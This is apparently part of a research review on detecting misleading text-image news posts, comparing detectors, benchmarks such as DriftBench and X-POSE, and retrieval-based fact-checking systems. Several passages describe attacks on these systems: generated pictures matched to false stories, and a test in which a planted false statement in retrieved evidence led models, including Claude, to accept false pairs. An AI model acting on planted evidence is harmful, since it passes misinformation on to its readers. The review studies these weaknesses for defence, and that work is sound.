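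A detector that compares text with images needs a robust text encoder too. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's text encoder to withstand small changes in wording. Combined with a robust image encoder, it matched texts and images under attack better than standard CLIP did. This is probably the most relevant defence for detectors that use similarity scores, but they tested it on finding matching items, not on judging news. It also addresses only changes that distort the embeddings, so it would not expose the Glastonbury post, whose photograph is unaltered.

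## Generated, rewritten and missing content

SAFE assumes that fake news will mismatch its pictures, partly because nobody can photograph an event that never happened. But someone who invents a riot can now use an image generator to make a picture from the story, so the text and picture will match.

Besides hiding some fakes, this could turn a mismatched picture into evidence that a post is true. In the worked example, 60% of misleading posts and 20% of true ones had mismatched pictures, so a mismatch raised the probability that a post is misleading from 10% to 25%. Suppose image generators reduce the 60% to 10%, while the 20% stays the same because honest publishers still use stock photographs. A mismatch would then lower the probability from 10% to about 5%, and a detector that still treated it as a warning sign would mostly flag true posts.

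### New versions of old news

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Drifting Away from Truth*, built a test set called DriftBench to measure how generated content affects detectors based on vision-language models. They took 2,000 true pairs and 2,000 out-of-context pairs from NewsCLIPpings and made three variants of each, for 16,000 items in all. The true pairs got a new picture, a reworded text or both. The variants of the out-of-context pairs were:

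- a new version of the picture beside the same mismatched text;
- a genuine picture with an invented false text;
- an invented false text with a picture generated to match it.

GPT-4o wrote the texts, and two versions of the image generator FLUX.1 made the pictures. Three graduate students checked a sample of 160 variants meant to keep their original meaning. They judged that 98.6% of the variants of true pairs and 96.6% of the variants of out-of-context pairs kept it. They did not check the invented texts, so a few of those may be true by accident.

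The researchers tested three general models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-VL-Plus) and three systems designed to detect misinformation (CMIE, SNIFFER and LEMMA). The systems also received evidence from the web, such as the titles of pages on which the picture had appeared. The results for new pictures beside unchanged texts were:

| System | True pairs accepted, original → new picture | Out-of-context pairs caught, original → new picture |
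|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 35.7% | 91.1% → 93.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.2% → 53.5% | 87.5% → 91.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 91.1% → 62.7% | 56.3% → 64.7% |
| CMIE | 93.6% → 72.8% | 88.2% → 72.1% |
| SNIFFER | 93.2% → 76.0% | 76.2% → 71.1% |
| LEMMA | 92.8% → 83.1% | 66.5% → 54.7% |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about a quarter of the true pairs when they had their original photographs and almost two thirds when they had new pictures. All three general models flagged more true pairs with the new pictures, and also caught slightly more of the out-of-context pairs. The three specialised systems wrongly flagged more true pairs and missed more out-of-context ones. The paper's headline figure, an average fall of 14.8 points in F1, matches the average for this variant alone.

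Rewording the text of true pairs had little effect. Claude's acceptance rate for them fell by 5.5 points, and the other systems' rates changed by less than two points.

### Opposite errors from one habit

The invented stories led to the opposite error. The table shows how often each system flagged three kinds of item. In the last two columns, a model generated both the text and the picture.

| System | False text, genuine picture | False text, matching generated picture | True story, reworded text and new picture |
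|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.5% | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.5% | 75.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 59.8% | 45.7% | 38.1% |
| CMIE | 75.1% | 23.1% | 27.6% |
| SNIFFER | 78.3% | 17.9% | 25.2% |
| LEMMA | 73.8% | 25.5% | 17.2% |

(The paper's appendix labels the false items as reworded, but the test set contains no reworded fakes, so these must be the invented ones.)

Every system was much more likely to accept a false story when it came with a matching picture, and SNIFFER accepted more than four in five of these stories. One was a false report that Donald Trump had praised a convention speech by Ted Cruz. The generated picture showed a crowd at a political event, and SNIFFER's output gave the close match between text and picture as a reason to accept the story.

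The errors on true stories also seem to come from treating agreement as truth. One caption described a 27-year-old, known for partying, who was returning to Afghanistan. The page titles found for the original photograph identified him as Prince Harry, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the pair. The new picture showed a soldier in a military helicopter, and the titles found for it were about helicopters. GPT-4o-mini flagged this pair because the caption doesn't mention helicopters.

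When a model had generated both the text and the image, GPT-4o-mini flagged true and false stories about equally often, and CMIE and SNIFFER flagged true ones more often. On an equal mix of true and false stories, five of the six systems would get between 46% and 54% right, about the same as guessing. The sixth, Claude, would get 60%. Changing how readily the systems flag stories would not fix this, because reducing one kind of error would mostly increase the other.

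The Prince Harry example also shows that comparison is not the only possible cause. A new picture has no history on the web, so the system loses the evidence that identified the original. Li and colleagues sorted the systems' mistakes by cause. For true stories, they attributed more mistakes to misreading the text and image together than to poorer evidence. These two causes must often be hard to separate, since the evidence affects how a model reads the picture.

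The researchers asked the general models whether there was misinformation "between the given image and text", which may also have encouraged the habit. Taken literally, that wording excludes a false story with a matching picture. The models might have caught more of these stories if asked whether the claim was true. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are old by the standards of late 2026, so these error rates probably don't describe current models.

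### Is a true story with a generated picture still true?

DriftBench counts a true story with a new picture as true, which is debatable. If an accurate report of a bushfire runs beside a generated picture of firefighters, a reader who takes the picture for a photograph will wrongly believe that those people and flames existed. A clear label would prevent this. If the text names someone, a new version of the photograph may also show a different face.

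The students who checked the variants judged only whether each pair still conveyed the original meaning, not whether it would mislead anyone. Under a stricter rule that treats unlabelled generated pictures as misleading, the ranking of the systems would reverse, with GPT-4o-mini first (it flagged 64% of these pairs) and LEMMA last (17%). GPT-4o-mini would still deserve only limited credit, because the reason it gave in the Prince Harry case was a mismatch, not that the picture was artificial.

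The false stories don't have this problem, because an invented event is false whatever picture goes with it. This makes them the stronger evidence against relying on agreement between text and image.

### Planted evidence

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of planting false evidence. They had GPT-4o write a statement that supported or contradicted each caption, then added it to the five pieces of evidence that the system had retrieved. They ran this test on pairs with new pictures.

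In the preprint, the main table for this test repeats the accuracies from the earlier test of new pictures, so it does not show the effect of planted evidence at all. The preprint's appendix gives different figures, and the version that Li and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 corrects the main table to match them:

| System | Accuracy with new pictures | With planted evidence as well |
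|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CMIE | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| SNIFFER | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| LEMMA | 68.9% | 41.9% |

Half the items are true, so the three systems below 50% did worse than guessing. GPT-4o-mini accepted only 3.3% of true pairs. LEMMA lost 27 points, more than any other system and far more than SNIFFER's 3.2, although the published text describes LEMMA as one of the more stable systems.

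In one example, a picture of a horse accompanied an unrelated caption about the trainer Nicky Henderson and his Cheltenham Gold Cup winner. Claude flagged the pair at first, but when the planted statement at the top of the list repeated the caption's claim, Claude accepted the pair and cited that statement as support.

This is a severe test, because the researchers put the false statement directly into the evidence. A real attacker would first have to get a page into the search results for that picture or text. The test measures how much damage such a page could do, but not how easily someone could plant it.

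### Detectors trained on generated posts

The general models in DriftBench had no special training on generated news. Shen and colleagues, who compiled the Weibo26 collection of Chinese posts, both trained and tested detectors on generated posts.

To make the generated posts, the researchers had models write texts for photographs from true news stories. Some texts were accurate, and others had a wrong name, place, date, number or cause. The researchers also had six image generators make pictures to match the texts of true and false stories. No post has both a generated text and a generated image. All three reviewers had to agree on each post, and the researchers remade or dropped those that failed. They also left out the original of each generated post and kept posts about the same event in the same data split, so a detector could not get answers right just by remembering the source.

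Of the 15,154 posts, 9,571 contain generated material. Eight existing detectors, retrained on the collection, reached accuracies from 81.0% (MVAE, from 2019) to 89.5% (MIMoE-FND, from 2025). MIMoE-FND reached 90.0% on Weibo-21, which predates modern image generators. Generated content therefore doesn't necessarily make a detector much less accurate if it has trained on similar examples. However, the generated material in the training and test posts came from the same generators, so these results don't show how accurate the detectors would be with a new one.

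The researchers' own detector, GAHR, reached 91.0%. It first makes an overall judgment from text and picture together, then adjusts it:

final score = overall score + gate × correction

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates for each post. The correction comes from details in the text, details in the picture, and a comparison of the two. GAHR compares them by computing the differences and products of corresponding numbers in the two representations. These kinds of calculation separated the swapped bridge photographs from the matching ones.

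Compared with MIMoE-FND, GAHR missed far fewer fakes (8.6% instead of 20.2%) but flagged more true posts (9.3% instead of 5.9%). It is unclear how much the comparison contributed, because the researchers removed the whole correction at once, which lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. They also tested the detector with only one input:

| Dataset | Image alone | Text alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMG (English, 2016–2024) | 77.8% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
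| Weibo-21 | 85.8% | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| Weibo26 | 64.1% | 88.8% | 91.0% |

The picture alone is nearly useless on Weibo26, since always answering "true" would score about 63% if the test set has the same share of true posts as the whole collection. One likely reason is that generated pictures accompany both true and false stories. Adding the picture to the text raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, less than on either older dataset. The text-only version was more accurate than every existing detector except MIMoE-FND, though newer encoders may explain some of its lead.

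GAHR can also learn to predict whether a post's text and picture are each generated. A version that sees only pictures recognised generated ones with 99.4% accuracy, while a text-only version reached 82.1% on generated texts. Adding these labels during training improved verdicts on true and false posts of every type, with larger gains on the false ones. If generated texts or pictures are more often false in this collection than elsewhere, the detector may have learned a pattern specific to the collection rather than a general link between generated content and falsehood.

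The detector again made both kinds of error. It accepted a false claim about a museum in Zibo that came with a matching generated picture, and it flagged an accurate text about thefts of public taps in Japan as fake.

### Training on artificial mismatches

An older way to make detectors generalize better is to create extra fakes by swapping pictures or names. Tahmasebi, Hakimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization for Multimodal Fake News Detection*, tested this approach on an earlier version of the Twitter data. They took 100 true posts and gave each a picture of a different event, which made the posts false by their definition. Their best detector had scored 93% on the original test set but flagged only 40 of the 100 altered posts.

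The researchers then added 258,488 captioned news photographs to the training data, along with versions with swapped photographs or replaced names in the captions. The retrained detector flagged all 100 posts with wrong pictures. It improved less on posts whose text named the wrong event, flagging 61 of 100, up from 51. Its accuracy on the original test set fell from 93% to 68%, where always answering "true" would score about 63%. A majority vote of three detectors trained on different data was only slightly more accurate, at 70%.

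Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that this training improves generalisation, and it does for the changes they made. But the original fakes made up only about 1% of the false training examples, and many fakes in the Twitter data have edited pictures that match their texts. The detector probably learned to look for mismatches and neglect other evidence. If so, it would be poor at detecting false stories with pictures generated to match them, though the researchers didn't test that.

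### Posts that lose their text or picture

To measure how well detectors cope with lost content, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Realible Multimodal Misinformation Recognition with Incomplete Modality*, removed between 25% and 100% of the words, and of the small squares that make up each picture, in 14 combinations. They removed the same shares in training as in testing. The accuracies on Weibo were:

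| Detector | Complete posts | No picture | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSLM | 92.3% | 88.7% | 48.9% |
| MIMoE-FND | 92.5% | 90.4% | 74.2% |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 83.0% | 80.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen-VL, fine-tuned | 81.7% | 77.9% | 53.7% |
| MMLNet, the researchers' detector | 95.2% | 91.2% | 92.2% |

The four existing detectors lost 2 to 4 points without the picture but 18 to 43 without the text. Removing only part of the content had smaller effects. With three quarters of the words and a quarter of the picture removed, MIMoE-FND still scored 80.1% and MMLNet 92.6%.

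MMLNet has separate classifiers for the text, the picture and the combination, and learns how much weight to give each. It also adds a small network, called an adapter, to each encoder and mixes its output with the original embedding:

new embedding = α × adapter output + (1 − α) × original embedding

A further training loss pulls posts with the same label together and pushes posts with opposite labels apart. It gives extra weight to difficult cases, where posts share a label but look different or look alike but have opposite labels. When half of each input was missing, adding this loss raised accuracy on Weibo by 4.1 points for NSLM and 5.1 points for MIMoE-FND.

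Many methods for other tasks try to reconstruct a missing input from the one that remains. Zhou and colleagues reject this for misinformation because a mismatch between text and image may be what makes a post false. If a post about Murmansk is missing its original photograph of a bridge in Chile, a picture reconstructed from the text will show Murmansk and hide the mismatch. Whoever wrote the post could hide it in the same way by using an image generator.

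MMLNet scored a remarkable 92.2% from pictures alone. If either the text or the picture alone predicts the label more than 91% of the time, most of these posts can be classified without comparing the two. Pictures were less predictive on Pheme, a set of English tweets about breaking news, where MMLNet scored 80.0% without the text. Giving every tweet the same label would score 71.3%.

### When the label no longer fits

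These scores also assume that a post's original label still applies after its text or picture is removed. Qian and colleagues instead gave the text and the picture separate labels where the datasets' annotations allowed it. In FineFake, one of their two datasets, they label both the text and the picture of an out-of-context pair as real. When only the text is fabricated, they label it as fake and leave the picture out of the picture-only test because its status is unknown.

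Four existing detectors did very badly on FineFake's pictures by this standard. They were trained on complete posts and scored 77–80% macro-F1 on those. Given a picture without its text, they labelled almost everything fake and recognised at most 1.1% of the genuine pictures. Their thresholds may not suit incomplete posts, as in the earlier deletion tests, but a platform that used these detectors unchanged would flag nearly every picture posted without text.

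The researchers' method, HMDR, modifies a vision-language model's attention heads, the parts that decide which words and image regions influence each other. Some heads attend mostly to the text and others mostly to the picture. If p is the share of a head's attention that goes to the text, adjusted for the number of text and image tokens, HMDR divides the head among three groups:

text: p²

picture: (1 − p)²

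interaction: 2p(1 − p)

A head with p = 0.8 counts 64% towards text, 4% towards the picture and 32% towards the interaction. On complete posts, HMDR strengthens any group that receives less than a third of the attention and weakens any that receives more. During training, it also replaces a post's picture with another post's and penalises the model if its representation of the text changes, and does the same with text and picture reversed. This penalty doesn't apply to the interaction group, so the model can still learn to compare the two.

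The table compares HMDR with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. The second dataset is the *New York Times* part of MDSM. About half of its complete test posts are genuine news, and the rest have manipulated text, pictures or both.

| Remaining half | Genuine half of a fake post recognised, ordinary → HMDR | Fake half caught, ordinary → HMDR |
|---|---|---|
| FineFake, text | 20.7% → 44.1% | 74.8% → 75.9% |
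| FineFake, picture | 24.8% → 65.4% | 71.5% → 40.8% |
| MDSM, text | 61.8% → 99.2% | 99.7% → 95.6% |
| MDSM, picture | 12.8% → 61.9% | 74.0% → 70.2% |

HMDR was much better at recognising genuine halves, and in three of the four cases it lost little accuracy on fake ones. The exception was FineFake's pictures. HMDR recognised 82% of all genuine pictures there, including those from true posts, instead of 51%, but its detection rate for fake ones fell by 31 percentage points. The average of the two rates stayed at 61%, so HMDR mainly labelled more of these pictures as genuine and did not get better at telling real from fake.

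Qian and colleagues also tried replacing a post's missing text or picture with the one from a similar training post. This helped the fine-tuned model on FineFake's pictures but hurt it on FineFake's texts and on both the texts and pictures of MDSM. On MDSM, its average macro-F1 fell from 72.7% to 62.1%.

Treating the halves separately may make HMDR slightly worse at detecting fake news in complete posts. Its macro-F1 on complete FineFake posts was 81.7% with the penalty for changed representations and 83.1% without it. On MDSM, the score was 0.4 points higher with the penalty. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

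## Checking the pair against outside evidence

The writer of a misleading post chooses both the text and the picture, so a match between them isn't independent evidence for either. On one view, text and image therefore cannot verify each other. A detector has to check the text against other reports and find out where the picture came from. Professional fact-checkers mostly work this way. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that fact-checkers used written sources for 85% of 352 claims with pictures, and reverse image search for 67%.

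### A flood in the wrong year

Suppose a post pairs a photo of a flooded high street with a caption that names the town and dates the flood to March 2026. The photo does show that town, but it was taken during a flood in 2021.

A detector that compares the image directly with the caption finds water, shops and perhaps the town's name on a sign, all of which fit the caption. Changing "2026" to "2021" in the caption would hardly alter the similarity score, because nothing in the image shows the year.

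A text search exposes the error only if there was no flood in March 2026. If the town flooded again that month, news reports will support the caption, and a system that checks only the text will accept the post as genuine.

A reverse image search may find the photograph in a news report from 2021. The photograph can't be newer than its earliest copy, so it can't show a flood in 2026, whatever the text search found. The system is still comparing text with image, but it now checks the date in the caption against the picture's history, which the pixels don't contain.

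*Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case of the same kind. A post claimed that a photograph was of a Muslim congresswoman training at an al-Qaeda camp. Web pages showed that the photograph dates from 1978 and that she was born in 1982.

### Searching with each half of the post

Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2021), in *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images*, built an early system that automates such searches. It works in four steps:

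1. It searches with the picture and collects captions and page titles from up to 20 results, plus a list of names and topics that Google associates with the picture.
2. It searches with the caption and collects up to 10 pictures.
3. It compares the caption with the texts it found, and the picture with the pictures it found.
4. It adds a direct comparison of the original caption and picture, using a fine-tuned CLIP model, and a small network turns everything into a probability that the pair is false.

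Many search results are irrelevant, so the third step uses attention to give more weight to those that resemble the post. If q is the embedding of the caption or picture, and a and c are two learned versions of each result's embedding, then

weights = softmax(q·a)

output = q + weighted sum of the c's

The system also counts the objects two pictures share and checks whether a name in the caption appears in the texts it found.

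The researchers tested successive versions on NewsCLIPpings:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First version, with web evidence but no direct comparison | 73.5% |
| The same without the pictures found | 62.5% |
| The same without the captions and titles found | 57.4% |
| The same without the list of names and topics | 71.8% |
| First version plus normalisation | 84.2% |
| After removing exact copies of true pairs | 80.3% |
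| After adding the check for shared names | 81.2% |
| After adding the direct comparison | 82.6% |
| Final version | 84.7% |

Captions and pictures from the web both seem important, but the losses from removing them were measured on a poorly trained version of the detector. Normalisation raised accuracy by almost 11 points without adding any information, since it only rescales each component's output before the final network. The final version might therefore lose much less without one kind of evidence. The direct comparison added only 1.4 points.

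Web evidence reduced both kinds of error. The CLIP model alone missed 32% of the mismatched pairs and wrongly flagged 36% of the true ones, while the final system missed 15% and wrongly flagged 16%. Evidence also helped people, as eight crowd workers who saw it averaged 81% accuracy on 100 pairs, compared with 80% for the system on the same pairs. Luo and colleagues' workers averaged 65.6% without evidence, though on different pairs.

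The system would probably still accept the flood post. The 2021 captions would mention the same town and a flood, so the names would overlap and the sentences would look alike. The system's training data also contained no captions with false dates.

### Six similarity scores

In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested how much of this machinery is necessary. Their baseline, MUSE, takes the text, the picture, the most similar text found and the most similar picture found. It computes the CLIP similarity of every pair and passes the six scores to a simple classifier.

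MUSE scored 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings, compared with 84.7% for Abdelnabi and colleagues' 2021 system, 88.4% for SNIFFER, which uses a large language model, and 90.3% for RED-DOT. Much of MUSE's lead over the 2021 system comes from its larger CLIP model, since it scored 85.4% with a smaller one. On VERITE's true and out-of-context pairs, MUSE scored 80.6% and RED-DOT 76.9%.

The researchers also tried subsets of the six numbers:

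| Similarities used | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE, true and out-of-context pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text with picture | 80.7% | 70.9% |
| Picture with picture found | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| Text with text found | 71.8% | 52.2% |
| All except text with picture | 85.6% | 69.7% |
| All six | 90.0% | 80.5% |

Direct comparison contributes much more here than in the 2021 system. Removing it lowered the score by 4.4 points on NewsCLIPpings and 10.8 on VERITE, even though the classifier still had all the web evidence.

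The researchers don't take MUSE's success as evidence that it checks facts. The true pairs in NewsCLIPpings come from four major news outlets, so a search often returns the original article or a closely related one. The median similarity between a caption and the text found was 0.63 for true pairs and 0.32 for mismatched ones. A classifier can therefore do well by accepting any pair for which the search returns a near-copy. The rule is simple enough that one version of MUSE remained highly accurate when trained on about 710 examples.

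The rule fails on miscaptioned images. MUSE detected only 12.4% of those in VERITE, and its accuracy on true and miscaptioned pairs together was 51.2%, about the same as guessing. False captions were more similar to the texts the search found (median 0.46) than true captions were (0.32). The search probably returned pages that repeated or debunked the false claim, and a similarity score does not distinguish these from pages that confirm it. The same mistake would make the flood post look more credible if other people had already shared it.

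### Evidence from before the post

Leaked evidence, such as the original article or a later fact-check, gives away the answer but might not be available when a detector judges a new post. Abdelnabi and colleagues removed exact copies of true pairs only if they came from the same website, so near-copies and copies on other sites remained.

AVerImaTeC, the collection that Cao and colleagues used for a 2026 competition, has stricter rules. Its evidence must predate the claim, and its ready-made pool of web pages excludes fact-checking sites. The organisers also added plausible but irrelevant pages, which they found by searching with altered names, dates and events. They could not control what the competing models had learned in training, and only 22 of the 352 test claims appeared after the winning system's model was trained. That system did better on those 22 claims than on the older ones.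 Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain its win, but the newer claims are too few to be sure.

Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran their tests on real posts from X. Their dataset, X-POSE, has 5,704 posts with labels from Community Notes, about half of them misleading. It excludes posts with edited or AI-generated pictures. Almost exactly half of the articles they retrieved were newer than the post, so they repeated their tests using only older articles. In the strictest test, they also trained on older posts and tested on newer ones.

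| System | All evidence | Older evidence only | Older evidence, newer test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 53.4% | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| AITR | 58.5% | 58.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.3% | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| TRENT, the researchers' detector | 63.1% | 62.2% | 60.1% |

The scores are macro-F1. On X-POSE, MUSE scores close to chance, although it had rivalled the best systems on NewsCLIPpings. The researchers conclude that X-POSE avoids the search shortcut. MUSE's score may also have dropped because X-POSE has a harder mix of posts, including miscaptioned images, on which MUSE was already at chance. Removing newer articles made little difference to any of these systems' scores, so leaked evidence probably wasn't raising them much.

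Some of the remaining errors come from the labels. One post joked that a speaker behind rain-streaked protective glass looked frozen in an ice cube, and it is labeled misinformation because of a note that almost all raters rejected. TRENT scored 70.8% on the 120 test posts whose notes at least 90% of raters found helpful.

### Removing one check at a time

TRENT relates the text to the web evidence, the picture to the web evidence, and the text to the picture. For each relation, it calculates differences and products, as GAHR does. The researchers removed parts of it in turn:

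| Version of TRENT | All 557 test posts | 120 posts with the clearest labels |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63.1% | 70.8% |
| No web evidence | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| No direct comparison of text and picture | 58.5% | 65.8% |
| No picture | 57.6% | 58.3% |

Without the direct comparison, TRENT still receives the text and the picture and relates each to the web evidence. The 4.6-point loss is therefore unusually good evidence that comparing the two helps on real posts. On the full test set, removing the comparison hurt slightly more than removing all web evidence. However, each result comes from a single training run, and on the smaller set one post changes the score by almost a point.

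*MERIT* combines separate checks by prompting GPT-4o-mini, without any training. One module looks for signs that a model generated or altered the picture, and another judges whether the picture shows what the headline describes. A third writes up to nine search questions about the headline and summarises the answers. A final prompt then applies fixed rules, which pass a post only if all three checks come out well. The results on 1,000 posts from MMFakeBench, 70% of them misleading, were:

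| Version of MERIT | Accuracy | Misleading posts caught | True posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.1% | 79.1% | 34.3% |
| No image forensics | 69.1% | 71.7% | 37.0% |
| No image-text comparison | 69.5% | 72.7% | 38.0% |
| No web search | 72.9% | 71.4% | 23.7% |
| Final prompt only | 70.8% | 100% | 97.3% |

The web search caught 54 more misleading posts but also flagged 32 more true ones, which raises accuracy on this test set. If only 100 of 1,000 posts were misleading, it would catch about 8 more of them and flag about 96 more true posts.

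The image-text comparison appears to reduce both missed fakes and false alarms, but the last row casts some doubt on the drop in false alarms. With no checks, the final prompt flags nearly everything, so removing a module may raise false alarms simply because the rules require an answer that is now missing. The increase in fakes caught is more convincing because it occurs on out-of-context pairs, as expected. The comparison raised the share of those caught from 56.0% to 69.7%.

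Web search raised that share by only 2.3 points. MERIT searches for the headline but does not run a reverse image search, so it cannot directly detect that a flood photograph is five years old. The search helped most with false text, raising the share caught from 68.7% to 84.3%.

MERIT's headline F1 score of 81.7%, calculated for the "misleading" label alone, is lower than the 82.4% a detector would get by flagging every post as misleading.

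*T2Agent* (2025) lets a model choose which checks to run, using tree search to explore several lines of investigation and spend more effort on the promising ones. On a harder version of the MMFakeBench task, where systems must also name the type of falsehood, the score rose from 39.8% with a fixed sequence of checks to 53.5% with tree search. Adding Google search and a tool for identifying objects raised it only to 56.8%. The system stops once one check finds a falsehood with high confidence. This resembles the "either" rule, which tends to increase false alarms, but the paper doesn't report how many true posts the system flagged.

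### Results and costs from a 2026 competition

The AVerImaTeC competition was part of FEVER, an annual workshop on automated fact-checking. Systems had to label claims as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or having conflicting evidence. A correct label counted only if the system also found enough of the evidence that human annotators had used. The winner scored 54.5% and the organisers' baseline 11.4%.

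Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Take It All*, came second with 53.7%. They ran every search on every claim, because a model that picks its own tools may pick the wrong ones. They tested the parts with a smaller model on 152 other claims:

| Version | Competition score | Label accuracy | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 33.6% | 71.1% | 475 |
| No search by picture alone | 32.5% | 72.4% | 266 |
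| No text search | 17.1% | 58.6% | 436 |
| No search by text and picture together | 11.8% | 44.1% | 291 |
| Pictures shrunk to an eighth of their size | 33.1% | 64.5% | 76 |

Searching with text and picture together helped the most. Without it, the system labeled 69 claims "not enough evidence", although that label was correct for only 6. Searching by picture alone added little, probably because the combined search had already found similar material.

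We can learn almost nothing about false alarms from these figures, because only four of the 152 claims were true. Always answering "refuted" would give a label accuracy of 93%, higher than any version tested, including the one that came second. The evidence scores are also doubtful, because Cao and colleagues found that the automatic scores agreed only weakly with human ratings, and hardly at all on the winning system's coverage of the evidence.

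The system in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026) is much simpler and came third with 34.7%. It runs one text search and one reverse image search per picture, discards pages newer than the claim, and gives the rest to GPT-5.1 in a single request. The model costs 1.3 cents per claim and the image search 0.3 cents. Downloading the pages can add as much as 5 cents per picture, although free software could replace the paid service.

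MERIT costs about $16 per 1,000 posts, so a platform with a million picture posts a day would pay about $16,000 daily to check them all. It would therefore probably run the search only on posts that a cheaper detector had already marked as suspicious. Posts that the cheaper detector passes, such as the flood post, would never reach the search.

### What searching repairs and what can go wrong

Retrieval can correct the main weakness of direct comparison, where a matching picture makes a false post look true. It can catch an old photograph with a false date if an earlier copy is online, and a false claim beside a decorative picture if other reports contradict it. It also makes it harder to deceive the detector, because whoever writes the post controls the caption and the picture but not news reports published elsewhere. However, cropping or altering the photograph might hide it from the search,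 and a newly generated picture has no earlier copies to find.

False alarms from illustrative pictures are harder to fix. Weak matches between text and picture accounted for 61% of MERIT's false alarms. It flagged a true report of a beached whale because the photograph showed a whale but not where it was. A search for the headline can confirm the event, but MERIT's rules still make it reject a post whose picture it rates a poor match.

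The biggest new problem is missing evidence. When news breaks, there may be no reports yet, and a genuine new photograph has no earlier copies. In an invented example, 20 of 100 flood pictures are old, and a search finds earlier copies of 12 of them. Of the 88 pictures without an earlier copy, 8 (9%) are old, so an empty result makes it less likely that a picture is old but doesn't rule it out. A system that treats an empty result as a warning would flag all 80 genuine new pictures.

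MERIT made this kind of mistake when it flagged a true report that Northwestern University had won American football's Gator Bowl, because it found little coverage. Evidence can be hard to find for older material too. Ullrich and Drchal often got no results for older or graphic pictures, and Cao and colleagues recommend using several image search engines. In X-POSE, 919 of the 5,704 posts had no relevant evidence. Systems also seem bad at recognising when evidence is insufficient. The competition's winner scored zero on claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence", although this could also have happened because its evidence did not match the annotators'.

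Irrelevant search results can mislead a system even when the right evidence exists. Abdelnabi and colleagues' system flagged one true pair because the texts it found covered the same topic but had little to do with the caption. Upravitelev and colleagues had a language model rate how useful each piece of evidence was and found that retrieved pictures helped on average but were sometimes highly misleading.

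Pages that repeat a falsehood are more dangerous, because they look like independent support. One post in X-POSE mocked students at Columbia University for misspelling "Palestine", but the photograph showed the University of Ottawa. The search returned an article from a highly biased website that made the same claim, and TRENT accepted the post. An attacker could publish such a page deliberately. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test this threat, but in DriftBench a single planted statement lowered one system's accuracy by 27 points.

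Filtering sources by reputation offers some protection. TRENT's score fell by 1.8 points when the researchers included social media and outlets with low credibility ratings. But 18,536 of the 44,559 pages they retrieved came from unrated sources, which the filter allows. A website newly set up by an attacker would normally be unrated too, so it would pass the filter.
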